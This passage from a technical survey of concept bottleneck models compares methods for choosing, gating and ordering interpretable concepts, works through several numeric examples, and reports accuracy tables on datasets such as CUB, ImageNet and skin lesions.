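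1. Find the concept that best matches the remaining error, meaning the one with the largest inner product with it, ignoring the sign. At the start, the remaining error is the whole image vector.
2. Add this concept and refit the weights of all the concepts chosen so far.
3. Subtract their weighted sum from the image vector to get the new remaining error.

In this invented example, the image vector is (5, 1, 1.6), each concept's vector has length 1 and the method may pick two concepts.

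| Concept | Vector | Match with the image | Match after choosing "red bill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red bill | (1, 0, 0) | 5.00 | 0 |
| orange bill | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 4.60 | 0.60 |
| forked tail | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 4.28 | 1.28 |

"Red bill" matches the image best and gets a weight of 5, which leaves an error of (0, 1, 1.6). The method then chooses "forked tail" over "orange bill", the second-best match for the whole image, because "red bill" already accounts for most of what "orange bill" could explain.

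Refitting gives "forked tail" a weight of 2 and lowers the weight of "red bill" from 5 to 3.8, because the two vectors overlap. The remaining error is (0, 1, 0), so the squared error is 1. Choosing the two concepts with the best initial matches, "red bill" and "orange bill", would have left a squared error of 2.56.

After every refit, the remaining error is at right angles to all the chosen concepts (*Disentangling Hallucinations*, 2026), so "red bill" has a match of 0 in the last column and the method never picks the same concept twice. The method also never drops an earlier choice, so it can miss a better pair in which neither concept is the best match on its own.

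Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) connected this procedure to information pursuit, which works like a game of twenty questions. Each step selects the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the target, given the answers so far. Calculating this expected gain takes a great deal of computation because it depends on every combination of earlier answers. According to *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025), Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed that a simple projection can replace the calculation under certain assumptions.

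This is plausible because, in the simplest case, where two quantities are jointly normal with correlation ρ, their mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²). This grows with the size of ρ, so the most strongly correlated concept is also the most informative. In the example, "forked tail" comes second because it adds more new information once "red bill" has been chosen. But the information is about the image vector, much of which may be unrelated to the label.

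### PCBM-ReD: rebuilding all the images

Orthogonal matching pursuit picks concepts for one image, and the next image may need others. To get a single vocabulary, PCBM-ReD, the method from *Concepts from Representations*, applies the same idea to many images at once. It looks for the set *C* that minimises

Σᵢ min over βᵢ of ‖*zᵢ* − Σ βᵢ(*c*) *t*(*c*)‖²,

where *zᵢ* is the vector of image *i*, *t*(*c*) is the vector of concept *c*, and the inner sum runs over the concepts in *C*. Each image can have its own weights, βᵢ, but all images share the concepts. The method adds the concept that lowers the total error most, refits and repeats. It also discards any candidate that is an exact combination of concepts it has already chosen.

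This selection uses no class labels, so it could favour concepts that describe large but irrelevant differences, such as differences in background. PCBM-ReD partly prevents this by having a language model rate every candidate from 1 to 10 before the selection and keeping only those rated above 6. The model gives high ratings to visible properties that distinguish the classes and low ratings to backgrounds.

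*Concepts from Representations* reports that, on average over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, 50 concepts gave reasonable accuracy and going beyond 300 barely improved it. The method did better than random selection and clustering, especially with small vocabularies. The number of concepts needed didn't depend on the number of classes. This fits the method's goal of rebuilding the image vectors, which depends on how varied the images are, not on how many classes they are sorted into.

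The paper's main result is an average accuracy of 87.0% on 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for an unrestricted linear classifier. However, the models in that comparison could use 650 or more concepts for a single image, which is enough to rebuild almost any of the backbone's 768-entry vectors. The result therefore does not show that models with small vocabularies lose little accuracy.

### Letting a language model propose concepts in rounds

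All these methods choose from a fixed pool, so they cannot pick a useful concept that the pool lacks. Researchers who work with text have often built the vocabulary in rounds instead. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Text Bottleneck Models, which use the current model's mistakes to guide the search for the next concept.

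Suppose a model predicts a restaurant review's star rating from "atmosphere" and "food quality". One reviewer praises both but complains about the limited menu and gives three stars, while another praises everything and gives five. The model predicts the same rating for both reviews. The method shows GPT-4 examples like these, and GPT-4 might propose adding "menu variety". GPT-4 also writes a question about the new concept and possible answers with scores, such as +1 for a wide variety and −1 for a narrow one. The method keeps the concept only if it improves predictions on 100 randomly chosen training texts. After 30 rounds, the vocabulary has at most 30 concepts.

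On three sentiment datasets, these models averaged 89.6%, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks, they averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for GPT-3.5. The largest difference was in detecting fake news, where they scored 75.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suspect that such tasks don't divide well into independent concepts. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

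GPT-4 also answers the concept questions for every new text, so the method is expensive. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this limited the tests to about 250 texts per dataset. The researchers also judged 25% of the concepts in the vocabularies to be redundant.

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, a method that produces smaller vocabularies without a large language model. It builds a pool of concepts once, by having a small language model list the topics in each text and then grouping similar topics. It scores each concept by multiplying the concept's importance to an existing classifier by how reliably a simple detector can find it in the classifier's features. At least 99% of the training texts must contain a concept from the first set. The method then adds concepts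 in rounds, taking them from groups that tend to occur in different texts.

To decide when to stop adding concepts, Bhan and colleagues train a second version of the model with a connection that bypasses the concepts. If this version is much more accurate, the concepts are still missing information that is useful for prediction. The method stops once the version without the bypass reaches 95% of the performance of the version with it. The final model has no bypass.

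The table compares the results with C3M, an earlier method that uses all the concepts in its pool. Here, both methods had the same pool and the same backbone, BERT, a widely used language model.

| Dataset | Unrestricted BERT | C3M | Concepts | CT-CBM | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.0% | 90.1% | 41 | 90.6% | 12 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.4% | 99.5% | 63 | 99.5% | 18 |
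| Legal clauses | 95.6% | 97.0% | 78 | 96.1% | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 57 | 56.7% | 15 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 91.6% | 68 | 92.7% | 14 |

CT-CBM removed about 70% to 80% of the concepts and was less accurate than C3M only on the legal clauses. On the medical abstracts, both methods were six points less accurate than BERT. The pool of concepts may have lacked something important, since the concepts that CT-CBM removed did not cause this gap. Choosing concepts from different groups reduced the number CT-CBM needed from 19 to 12 for the news and from 24 to 14 for the films.

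Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, search for even smaller sets, often of about five concepts. Their method, BC-LLM, starts with a full set and repeatedly tries to replace one concept:

1. It removes a concept and divides the training data at random into two parts.
2. A language model sees information from the first part and proposes replacements.
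3. The method compares how probable the labels in the second part are with the new concept and with the old one.
4. If the new concept makes them more probable, it always replaces the old one. If it makes them half as probable, it replaces the old one half of the time.

The language model can propose some poor concepts without much harm, because BC-LLM usually rejects them using the second part of the data. BC-LLM also accepts some worse concepts, which keeps the search from getting stuck as a greedy search can. About five passes through the set of concepts are often enough, so BC-LLM scores far fewer concepts than methods that start with a pool of thousands. Feng and colleagues report that it was more accurate than other interpretable methods on images, text and tabular data, and sometimes more accurate than unrestricted models. They also used it to help a hospital revise a model based on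 tabular data, and clinicians found the revised model easier to interpret and act on.

### Different vocabularies with the same accuracy

BC-LLM produces many sets of concepts instead of one, and combines their predictions. This is useful because the data often can't determine a single best set. Among sets used to predict whether patients will return to hospital, one might include whether a patient smokes and another whether the patient has quit. Models using these two sets could be equally accurate but suggest different things to a doctor. If a designer publishes only one model, readers can't see that the other would have done as well.

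Yan and colleagues' results show how little accuracy can reveal about the choice. They selected bird attributes from two pools, one written for the 200 species and one for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, most of which aren't birds. With 32 attributes, accuracy was 60.3% with the first pool and 60.4% with the second. (With 512 attributes, even random words did as well as GPT-3's descriptions.)

Some concepts may still be stable. Ludan and colleagues ran their method five times on the same restaurant reviews, and most runs found "food quality", "service quality" and "menu variety", which also had large weights. The other concepts varied, and the mean squared error in predicting star ratings ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. The two runs with the lowest error included concepts such as "overall restaurant quality", which nearly restates the rating, so the most accurate set of concepts may be the least informative.

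### Rare classes and varied appearances

A small shared vocabulary may also serve rare classes badly. Suppose a disease appears in 1% of images and the model can recognise it only with a concept that is useless for other diseases. Adding this concept raises overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a method that maximises overall accuracy will instead select any concept that adds two points elsewhere. The 100 texts that Ludan and colleagues use to test a new concept would contain only one example of such a class on average. LaBo's equal quota for each class protects against this, but it also makes LaBo's vocabulary so large. Average accuracy, which most of these papers emphasise, can barely fall when a model stops recognising a rare class.

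The same problem can occur within a class. One of the eight attributes that Yan and colleagues' method chose for birds describes a bright red head and breast, which fits the northern cardinal. But only the males are bright red; the females are mostly brown. A large weight on this attribute therefore helps the model recognise males but not females, which need other concepts. LaBo's coverage term is meant to include such variations, but each one makes the vocabulary longer. The alternative is to limit the number of concepts for each image. *AnyBottle* (2026) combines this limit with a compact shared set.

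## Using only the concepts each input needs

A model that limits the active concepts for each photograph can keep a fairly large vocabulary, including separate concepts for male and female cardinals.

### Switching concepts on and off

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, multiply each concept score by a gate, a variable that is 1 when the concept is on and 0 when it is off. For an image *x* with concept scores *cₘ*, the score for class *k* is

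*sₖ*(*x*) = Σₘ *wₖₘ* *zₘ*(*x*) *cₘ*(*x*),

where *zₘ* is the gate and *wₖₘ* is the usual final-layer weight. A concept that is off has no effect on any class. A limit on NEC doesn't achieve this. With five concepts per class and 200 classes, comparing the winning class with all the others may still involve the whole vocabulary.

New images need gates too, so the model computes them from the image's CLIP vector, *e*(*x*). Each concept has its own list of learned weights, *vₘ*, and its gate is on with probability

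*pₘ*(*x*) = σ(*vₘ* · *e*(*x*)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the Bernoulli version of the gate, named after the distribution of a single yes-or-no event. Training minimises the prediction error plus β times a penalty for each concept:

*p* ln(*p*/α) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − α)).

Panousis and colleagues set α to 0.0001. The penalty is almost 0 for a concept that is nearly always off, 3.9 for one that is on half the time and 9.2 for one that is always on. Switching a concept on therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction error by more than about 9.2β.

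They used the same vocabularies as the label-free model. With the larger of their two CLIP backbones, the gates usually raised accuracy.

| Dataset | Vocabulary | Average active concepts | Accuracy without gates | Accuracy with gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 2 | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 28 | 79.0% | 80.5% |
| CUB | 211 | 28 | 75.1% | 79.5% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 176 | 54.4% | 52.6% |
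| ImageNet | 4,505 | 314 | 77.9% | 79.3% |

The explanations are very short only for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Seven percent of a large vocabulary is still over 300 concepts, far more than most people would read.

It is also odd that removing concepts makes a model more accurate. The gates may help by removing noise from irrelevant concepts. But the model computes them from the whole CLIP vector, so the pattern of on and off gates can also carry information about the image that the concept scores lack. The gate for "red bill" might then be on because it helps identify the species, not because the bill is red.

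### Three kinds of gate

*Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compared the Bernoulli gate with two other gates. All three start from the same number, φ = *vₘ* · *e*(*x*).

- The L1 gate is σ(φ) itself, with a penalty on its size. It can become very small but never exactly zero.
- The L0 gate comes with a penalty on the number of non-zero gates. Training can't adjust a count gradually, so the method uses a substitute called the hard concrete distribution. It adds random noise to φ, turns the result into a number *s* between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly and cuts off the ends: *z* = min(1, max(0, *s*(ζ − γ) + γ)). If the stretched range runs from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1, any *s* below about 0.08 gives exactly 0 and any *s* above about 0.92 gives exactly 1.
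- The Bernoulli gate is either 0 or 1, with probability σ(φ) of being 1. Training uses a smooth approximation of this random choice.

After training, Panousis and Marcos kept only the concepts whose gates exceeded a threshold and refitted the final layer. They tested this on CUB with all 312 attributes, taking the concept scores either from a predictor trained on human labels or directly from CLIP.

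| Gate | Active concepts, trained predictor | Accuracy | Active concepts, CLIP | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 18 | 77.3% | 8 | 68.8% |
| L0 | 49 | 80.0% | 51 | 83.2% |
| Bernoulli | 11 | 77.5% | 14 | 76.4% |

The L0 gate appears most accurate only because it left more concepts on. The researchers chose each threshold to balance accuracy, sparsity and concept precision, so the rows differ in sparsity. When the gates left similar numbers of concepts on, their accuracy was similar, and all of them did much better than dropping the lowest concept scores. The number of active concepts therefore affects accuracy more than the kind of gate does.

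The concepts that the gates select may also vary between training runs. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), which uses Bernoulli gates to recognise AI-generated images, therefore checks how stable the selected concepts are across random seeds.

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) presents UCBM, which discovers its concepts in a trained network's activations. For each input, it uses only a few concepts to score all the classes. In the version that *AnyBottle* used for comparison, UCBM measures how similar the image is to each concept, uses gates to suppress the concepts with low similarity, and passes the rest to a sparse final layer. Because each gate depends on its own concept's similarity, the gates should add less hidden information than gates computed from the whole image.

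### Sparsemax and a learned temperature

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a function called sparsemax to choose concepts. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount, ξ, from every number in a list and replaces negative results with zero. ξ is the amount that makes the results add up to the temperature, τ.

Suppose three concepts have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. With τ = 1, sparsemax subtracts 0.25 and returns 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With τ = 0.2, it subtracts 0.7 and returns 0.2, 0 and 0. Lowering the temperature τ therefore leaves fewer concepts. Du and colleagues describe the opposite effect in their text, but their algorithm works as in this example, and their training lowers τ to make the model sparser.

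In their model, an additional network takes each concept's CLIP text vector and computes that concept's weight for every class. Sparsemax then sets some of each class's weights to zero. Training lowers τ until the NEC falls below about 30, then adjusts τ along with the rest of the model.

The method uses the same weights for every image, so it limits the number of concepts per class, as glm-saga does. Du and colleagues describe it as limiting the concepts active in each prediction, but that would require applying sparsemax to the concept scores of each image.

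The comparison with simpler ways of shortening the lists is still informative. These are the results with the larger backbone:

| Dataset | Cut to the 30 most effective concepts | Sparsemax, fixed τ | Sparsemax, learned τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 89.1% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.2% | 62.4% | 83.6% |
| CUB | 68.2% | 40.0% | 80.5% |
| Places365 | 50.4% | 35.0% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet | 75.2% | 49.1% | 80.6% |

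Sparsemax with a fixed temperature did worse than plain truncation on every dataset, so the advantage comes from learning the temperature, τ. Du and colleagues explain that a fixed temperature gives no control over sparsity and usually leaves too many concepts.

Because the weights come from the concepts' text vectors, a user can replace the whole vocabulary without retraining. But accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.6% to 51.7% with a new list of concepts from another language model, though truncation did far worse, at 15.1%. The new list for birds didn't contain "blue", and the model failed to recognise an indigo bunting.

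### Asking one question at a time

A gated model selects all its concepts at once. Information pursuit, which resembles a game of twenty questions, selects them one at a time. Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, built classifiers that follow this procedure. A designer supplies a set of questions, such as whether a patient has a certain symptom. The ideal next question is

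*q*(next) = arg max over *q* of *I*(*q*(*X*); *Y* | answers so far),

where *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the class *Y*.

An earlier version estimated this from a model of how all the answers and classes occur together. It took about 47 seconds per question on images of handwritten digits. Variational Information Pursuit, or V-IP, needs only 0.11 seconds because it replaces the calculation with two neural networks. The querier receives the answers so far and picks the next question. The classifier receives the answers and gives each class a probability. Training repeats three steps:

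1. Take a training example and reveal the answers to a random selection of questions.
2. Let the querier pick one more question, and reveal its answer.
3. Have the classifier predict the class from all these answers, and adjust both networks to reduce its error.

Later in training, the querier's own choices replace the random ones, so that the networks are trained on the sequences they will process in use. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that a querier that solved this training problem perfectly would always choose the most informative question.

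V-IP can stop when one class reaches a set probability, such as 99%. For tasks where the evidence may never determine the class, it can stop once further answers hardly change the uncertainty.

In one published example, V-IP diagnoses an artificial patient, with 200 possible diseases and questions about 328 symptoms. The patient first reports itching skin. V-IP then asks about other skin conditions, and the ten most probable diseases all involve the skin. In answer to question 11, the patient reports painful urination, which leaves balanitis and genital herpes as the main candidates. The remaining answers rule out typical symptoms of balanitis, and V-IP ends by giving genital herpes a probability of 80%.

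In another example, V-IP started with a question about the shape of a bird's bill and identified the bird as a Laysan albatross with over 99% confidence after 14 of 312 possible questions. The other likely species were all similar seabirds.

After 20 questions, V-IP diagnosed 68.1% of the artificial patients correctly, compared with 54.8% for REFUEL, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. With 400 possible diseases, V-IP's accuracy fell to 51.3%. On two small sets of real patients, a method that models all the answers together did slightly better than V-IP, probably because about 500 training examples were too few for V-IP's networks.

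The querier never receives the image or the patient's full record, so its choice of questions can't reveal anything beyond the earlier answers. This is an advantage over gates computed from the whole image. However, the classifier is an ordinary neural network. A reader can see that painful urination changed the probabilities, but no weight shows how that answer combined with the others. For birds, another network answers the questions, so a wrong early answer can lead to poor questions later.

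*Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) uses GPT-3 to write the questions and CLIP to answer them. It treats the choice between a chain of answers and a bottleneck model as a matter of preference. That seems right when a computer can easily supply all the answers. When each answer requires a medical test or a person's time, asking fewer questions also has a practical benefit. *IP-CRR* (2025) applies the same procedure to written reports on chest X-rays.

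### One list, used from the top

A simpler approach puts the concepts in one fixed order and trains the model to predict from any number of them, starting with the first. The usual training method is nested dropout, which draws a random length *l* at each step, sets every concept after the *l*-th to zero and adjusts the model to predict the class from the rest. Earlier concepts are kept more often, so the model learns to make good use of them.

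Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, train on several fixed lengths at once instead. (The name comes from Russian nesting dolls.) They order the concepts before training by repeatedly adding the one with the highest value of

*I*(*c*; *y*) − average of *I*(*c*; *c′*) over the concepts *c′* already chosen.

The first term favours concepts that reveal the class *y*, and the second penalises overlap. Each list length then gets its own final layer, and these layers share one backbone.

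The next table gives the accuracy on CUB and on LAD, another collection of images with labelled attributes.

| Concepts used | CUB | LAD |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% |
| All (112 for CUB, 256 for LAD) | 73.2% | 97.9% |

On CUB, 32 concepts work nearly as well as 112, but on LAD at least 128 are needed, and using 128 gave 94.6%. The order of the concepts matters most when the list is short. With eight concepts on CUB, random ordering lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 34% to about 3%.

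These lengths apply to a whole dataset, so the model doesn't use fewer concepts for easy photographs. A user who corrects concepts can still stop early by checking them from the top until the prediction is right. In a simulation on CUB, correcting the first 16 concepts raised accuracy to 88.7%, and correcting the first 32 raised it to 98.5%. The simulated user always gave the correct value, but real users would make some mistakes.

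Chen and colleagues also argue that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their proof assumes that each list is *r* times as long as the one before and that the probability of needing it falls by at least the same factor. On CUB, they estimated that the probability falls to 0.96 of its previous value at each step. If each step doubles the length of the list, their theorem implies that the expected number of checks grows roughly as *K*^0.95 for *K* concepts, almost in proportion to the vocabulary size.

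### AnyBottle: a different stopping point for each input

*AnyBottle* chooses and orders its own concepts, then decides for each input how far down the list to go. It starts with a frozen backbone and a sparse autoencoder, which supplies 8,192 candidate concepts for images. It also has a teacher, an unrestricted neural network trained on the same backbone's features. The model built from the selected concepts is the student. To choose each new concept, the method follows these steps:

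1. It fits the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts selected so far. The part that the sum fails to reproduce is the residual, *R*.
2. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and looks for blind spots, which are regions that matter to the teacher's prediction but not to the student's.
3. It makes a shortlist of up to 30 concepts that are strongly active in these regions in several images.
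4. It adds the concept with the highest value of ‖*c*ᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*‖, where *c* lists the concept's activations over all images. This step resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, but the target is the teacher's output instead of the image vector.
5. It retrains the student and repeats the process until the student is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

In one run on ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped identify chainsaws. The fifteenth added the concept of small spheres, which helped identify golf balls.

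The method then uses nested dropout to train the final model on the concepts in the order they were selected. For a new image, the model adds concepts from the top of the list until the probability of the most likely class passes a threshold, such as 90%. It ignores concepts that are barely active in the image. Unlike V-IP, it goes through the concepts in the same order every time, so the answers affect only when it stops.

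On six image datasets, the method selected 145 concepts on average, and its balanced accuracy averaged 0.4 percentage points below the teacher's. Balanced accuracy gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts selected | Difference from the teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (varied objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
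| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The selection procedure contributes to these results. Without searching for blind spots and filtering candidates, the method needed 191 concepts and scored 1.3 points below the teacher. With random selection, it needed 231 and scored 2.1 points below.

The models often need only the first concepts in the list. For Imagenette, the dog breeds, and the mixture of animals and machines, 27 concepts or fewer gave 90% of the model's full accuracy. For skin lesions, it took 135 concepts, and reaching 98% took more than twice as many. These figures use the same number of concepts for every image in a dataset, so they don't show how many a typical image needs.

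The number of concepts needed can vary widely between images. Two concepts were enough for 90% confidence that a photograph showed a gorilla, and three were enough for a boxer dog. A difficult photograph of a polar bear needed five concepts to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

The same method works on text with a different backbone and autoencoder. When sorting news articles into four topics, it selected about 94 concepts and reached 90.4%, 0.2 points below the teacher. When labeling sentences in medical abstracts by role, such as "methods" or "results", it used 100 concepts and matched the teacher at 76.0%. A linear classifier using all of the autoencoder's roughly 26,000 active features reached 73.6% on the medical sentences.

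The results were much worse with a weaker teacher, a small language model prompted to name the category. The student then used 30 concepts for the news, with 70.5% accuracy, and 23 for the medical sentences, with 43.8% accuracy. It was more accurate than its teacher on both tasks, but linear classifiers on all the features reached 88.3% on the news and 70.9% on the medical sentences. So the concepts needed for better predictions were available, but the teacher was a poor guide for choosing them. If a teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the student would learn it too.

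### Short explanations of a large model

A limit on active concepts shortens the explanation of a single decision, but someone who has to approve or repair the whole model still has to deal with the full vocabulary. In the gated ImageNet model, the 314 concepts active in one photograph may differ from those active in the next. Panousis and colleagues suggest summarising a class by averaging each gate's probability over all its images. A summary for cardinals would then include both the males' bright red and the females' brown, although no single bird needs both.

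Explanations that vary between inputs also make it harder to predict what the model will do. In a QPM model, a reader can see in advance that only the head separates a Rottweiler from a Doberman. A gated model may separate them by the head in one photograph and by a different concept in the next. Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to such methods. Without a consistent order of concepts, a designer can't simply cut the vocabulary to fit a smaller budget.

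When explanations also vary in length, a short one may only mean that the input was easy. Stopping early can also hide evidence. If the model stops once two concepts have made it 90% confident in the label "gorilla", the reader never sees a third concept that might have counted against that label. The 90% threshold is useful only if predictions made with that confidence are right about 90% of the time.

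*AnyBottle* reduces the first problem by drawing every explanation from one shared list. Someone could review all 34 concepts for Imagenette before using the model. Checking their names is worthwhile, because an automatic naming system called one concept a fuel nozzle even though that concept also responded to what were probably chainsaw handles. For skin lesions, where careful review matters most, a doctor would have to check 447 concepts.

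## What the restriction costs in accuracy

A shorter list of concepts is easier to check, but it usually makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet alone, the published drops in accuracy range from about one percentage point to more than 60. Much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers set up their comparisons.

### Same backbone, same budget

The accuracy gap, the usual measure of this loss, is the accuracy of an unrestricted model minus that of the restricted one. Both models need the same backbone, because a better backbone can hide the loss. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) lists 54.6% on Places365 for its best bottleneck model, about 11 points above the 43.7% it lists for the label-free model. But its best model used a much newer backbone. On a ResNet-50, the type of backbone behind the label-free result, a version of the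 paper's model reached only 35.4%, about 8 points below the label-free model.

*AnyBottle* reports gaps instead of raw accuracies for this reason. But a gap also depends on the unrestricted model, which is a small neural network on the backbone's features in *AnyBottle* and a linear classifier in Tapli and colleagues' work. If the unrestricted model is poor, even a heavily restricted one can come close to it. *AnyBottle* describes its unrestricted model for skin lesions as weak, so its gap of 2.2 points on that task is less impressive than it looks.

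The number of concepts a model may use affects its accuracy as much as the choice of backbone does. The label-free model reaches 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet with about 30 concepts per class, but Srivastava and colleagues measured 60.3% when they limited it to five per class.

### Counting weights or contributions

Srivastava and colleagues fix the budget with NEC, the average number of non-zero final-layer weights per class:

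NEC = (1/*C*) Σᵣ Σₖ **1**[*wᵣₖ* ≠ 0].

*C* is the number of classes, *wᵣₖ* is the weight of concept *k* for class *r*, and **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To reach an NEC of 5, they take the model on the glm-saga path whose NEC is closest to 5, then delete its smallest weights until the NEC is exactly 5. They report the accuracy at an NEC of 5 and the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

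NEC is an average per class, so it restricts tasks with few classes most. An NEC of 5 allows up to 5,000 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but only 35 for seven kinds of skin lesion, even though melanomas can vary in appearance as much as anything in ImageNet. A yes-or-no task with a single output score can use only five.

The number of contributing concepts, NCC, avoids this limit by counting what affects each decision. De Santis and colleagues define the contribution of concept *k* to class *r* on image *x* as *u* = |*wᵣₖ cₖ*(*x*)|, where *cₖ*(*x*) is the concept's score. With the contributions sorted from largest to smallest, the number of concepts needed is

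*nᵣ*(*x*) = min{*n* : *u*₍₁₎ + … + *u*₍ₙ₎ ≥ τ (*u*₍₁₎ + … + *u*₍K₎)},

where *K* is the vocabulary size and τ is the share to be covered, usually 0.95. NCC is the average of *nᵣ*(*x*) over all images and classes.

Suppose six concepts have non-zero weights for a class and contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on one photograph, for a total of 10. The three largest cover 90% and the four largest cover 95%, so this class adds six to the NEC count but four to NCC. With τ = 1, NCC would also count all six. The two concepts left out contribute 0.5 together, so omitting them could change the predicted class if another class were less than 0.5 behind. Because NCC is an average, a model with an NCC of 5 may need 15 concepts for some photographs.

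### Building the bottleneck from the model's own concepts

De Santis and colleagues used NCC to test their Mechanistic CBM, or M-CBM. They argue that concepts chosen in advance may not be useful for the task, or may be impossible to learn from the available images. Their method therefore starts with what a trained backbone already represents:

1. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of entries from the backbone's features. The researchers drop entries that are almost never active, as long as this hardly affects the backbone's predictions.
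2. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, looks at ten images that strongly activate an entry, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of those ten closely resemble the activating images, to bring out fine differences. The model suggests a short name, which may not be a class name, and the method merges entries with nearly identical names.
3. GPT-4.1 then checks up to about 1,000 images for the concept. It receives them in grids of 25, along with 25 typical examples of the concept.
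4. A new concept layer learns from these labels, while the backbone stays frozen.
5. The glm-saga solver fits a sparse final layer, with the penalty set to give the desired NCC.

Labelling is the most expensive step, at about $0.14 per concept, or $370 for ImageNet. It is also imprecise. In a test with CUB's attributes, GPT-4.1's labels matched the human annotators' on 69.5% of the images when the images were shown in grids and 74.0% when they were shown one at a time. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have cost about $9,250.

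The next table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5. Balanced accuracy matters for the skin lesions because some kinds are much more common than others.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | Skin lesions, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, labels changed | 69.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
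| *Discover-then-Name*, best backbone | 48.1% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 60.2% |

M-CBM loses 3.0 points on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. The label-free model loses between 11 and 19.

Two rows should be read with some caution. The model from *Discover-then-Name* works only with CLIP, so the accuracy gap between it and the unrestricted model includes the effect of a different backbone. For VLG-CBM, De Santis and colleagues tested their own variant because the original's concept labels partly reveal the class. The original reached 75.8% on birds and 73.2% on ImageNet at an NEC of 5. Relabelling ImageNet for the variant would have taken about 300 days on one GPU, so they have no ImageNet result for it.

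De Santis and colleagues also measured M-CBM with an NEC of 5, which shows how much the choice of count matters.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts in use, NEC 5 | Concepts in use, NCC 5 | Accuracy, NEC 5 | Accuracy, NCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 253 | 271 | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 29 | 47 | 69.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,343 | 2,572 | 71.2% | 72.2% |

As expected, NEC restricts the skin-lesion model most. Switching to NCC gives it 62% more concepts and raises its accuracy by 3.4 points, while the other two models gain about one point. But its balanced accuracy rises by only 1.2 points, about as much as the others. The extra concepts may mainly help with the most common lesions, and the case against NEC is weaker than it appears from plain accuracy.

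### Concepts arranged in a hierarchy

Most bottleneck models treat concepts as unrelated, although a school is a building and a dog is an animal. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses a backbone that represents such relationships. It places images and words in hyperbolic space, where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as a family tree widens with each generation. General concepts lie near the centre and specific ones further out.

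Each concept has a cone that opens outwards and becomes narrower the more specific the concept is. An image inside the cone for "building" counts as showing a building. The concept's score is

*a* = max(0, η − φ/ω),

where φ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, ω is half the cone's width and η sets how strict the test is. With η = 1.2, an image at half the angle of the cone's edge scores 0.7. An image at one and a half times that angle scores 0. Most concepts therefore score exactly zero on any one image, and only the sparse final layer needs training.

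This table compares the model's accuracy on ImageNet with that of a label-free model on the same backbone.

| Concepts per class | Hyperbolic model | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.9% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 26.0% |
| 50 | 52.3% | 40.6% |
| 100 | 56.8% | 46.2% |
| Best result without a limit | 58.1% | 57.9% |

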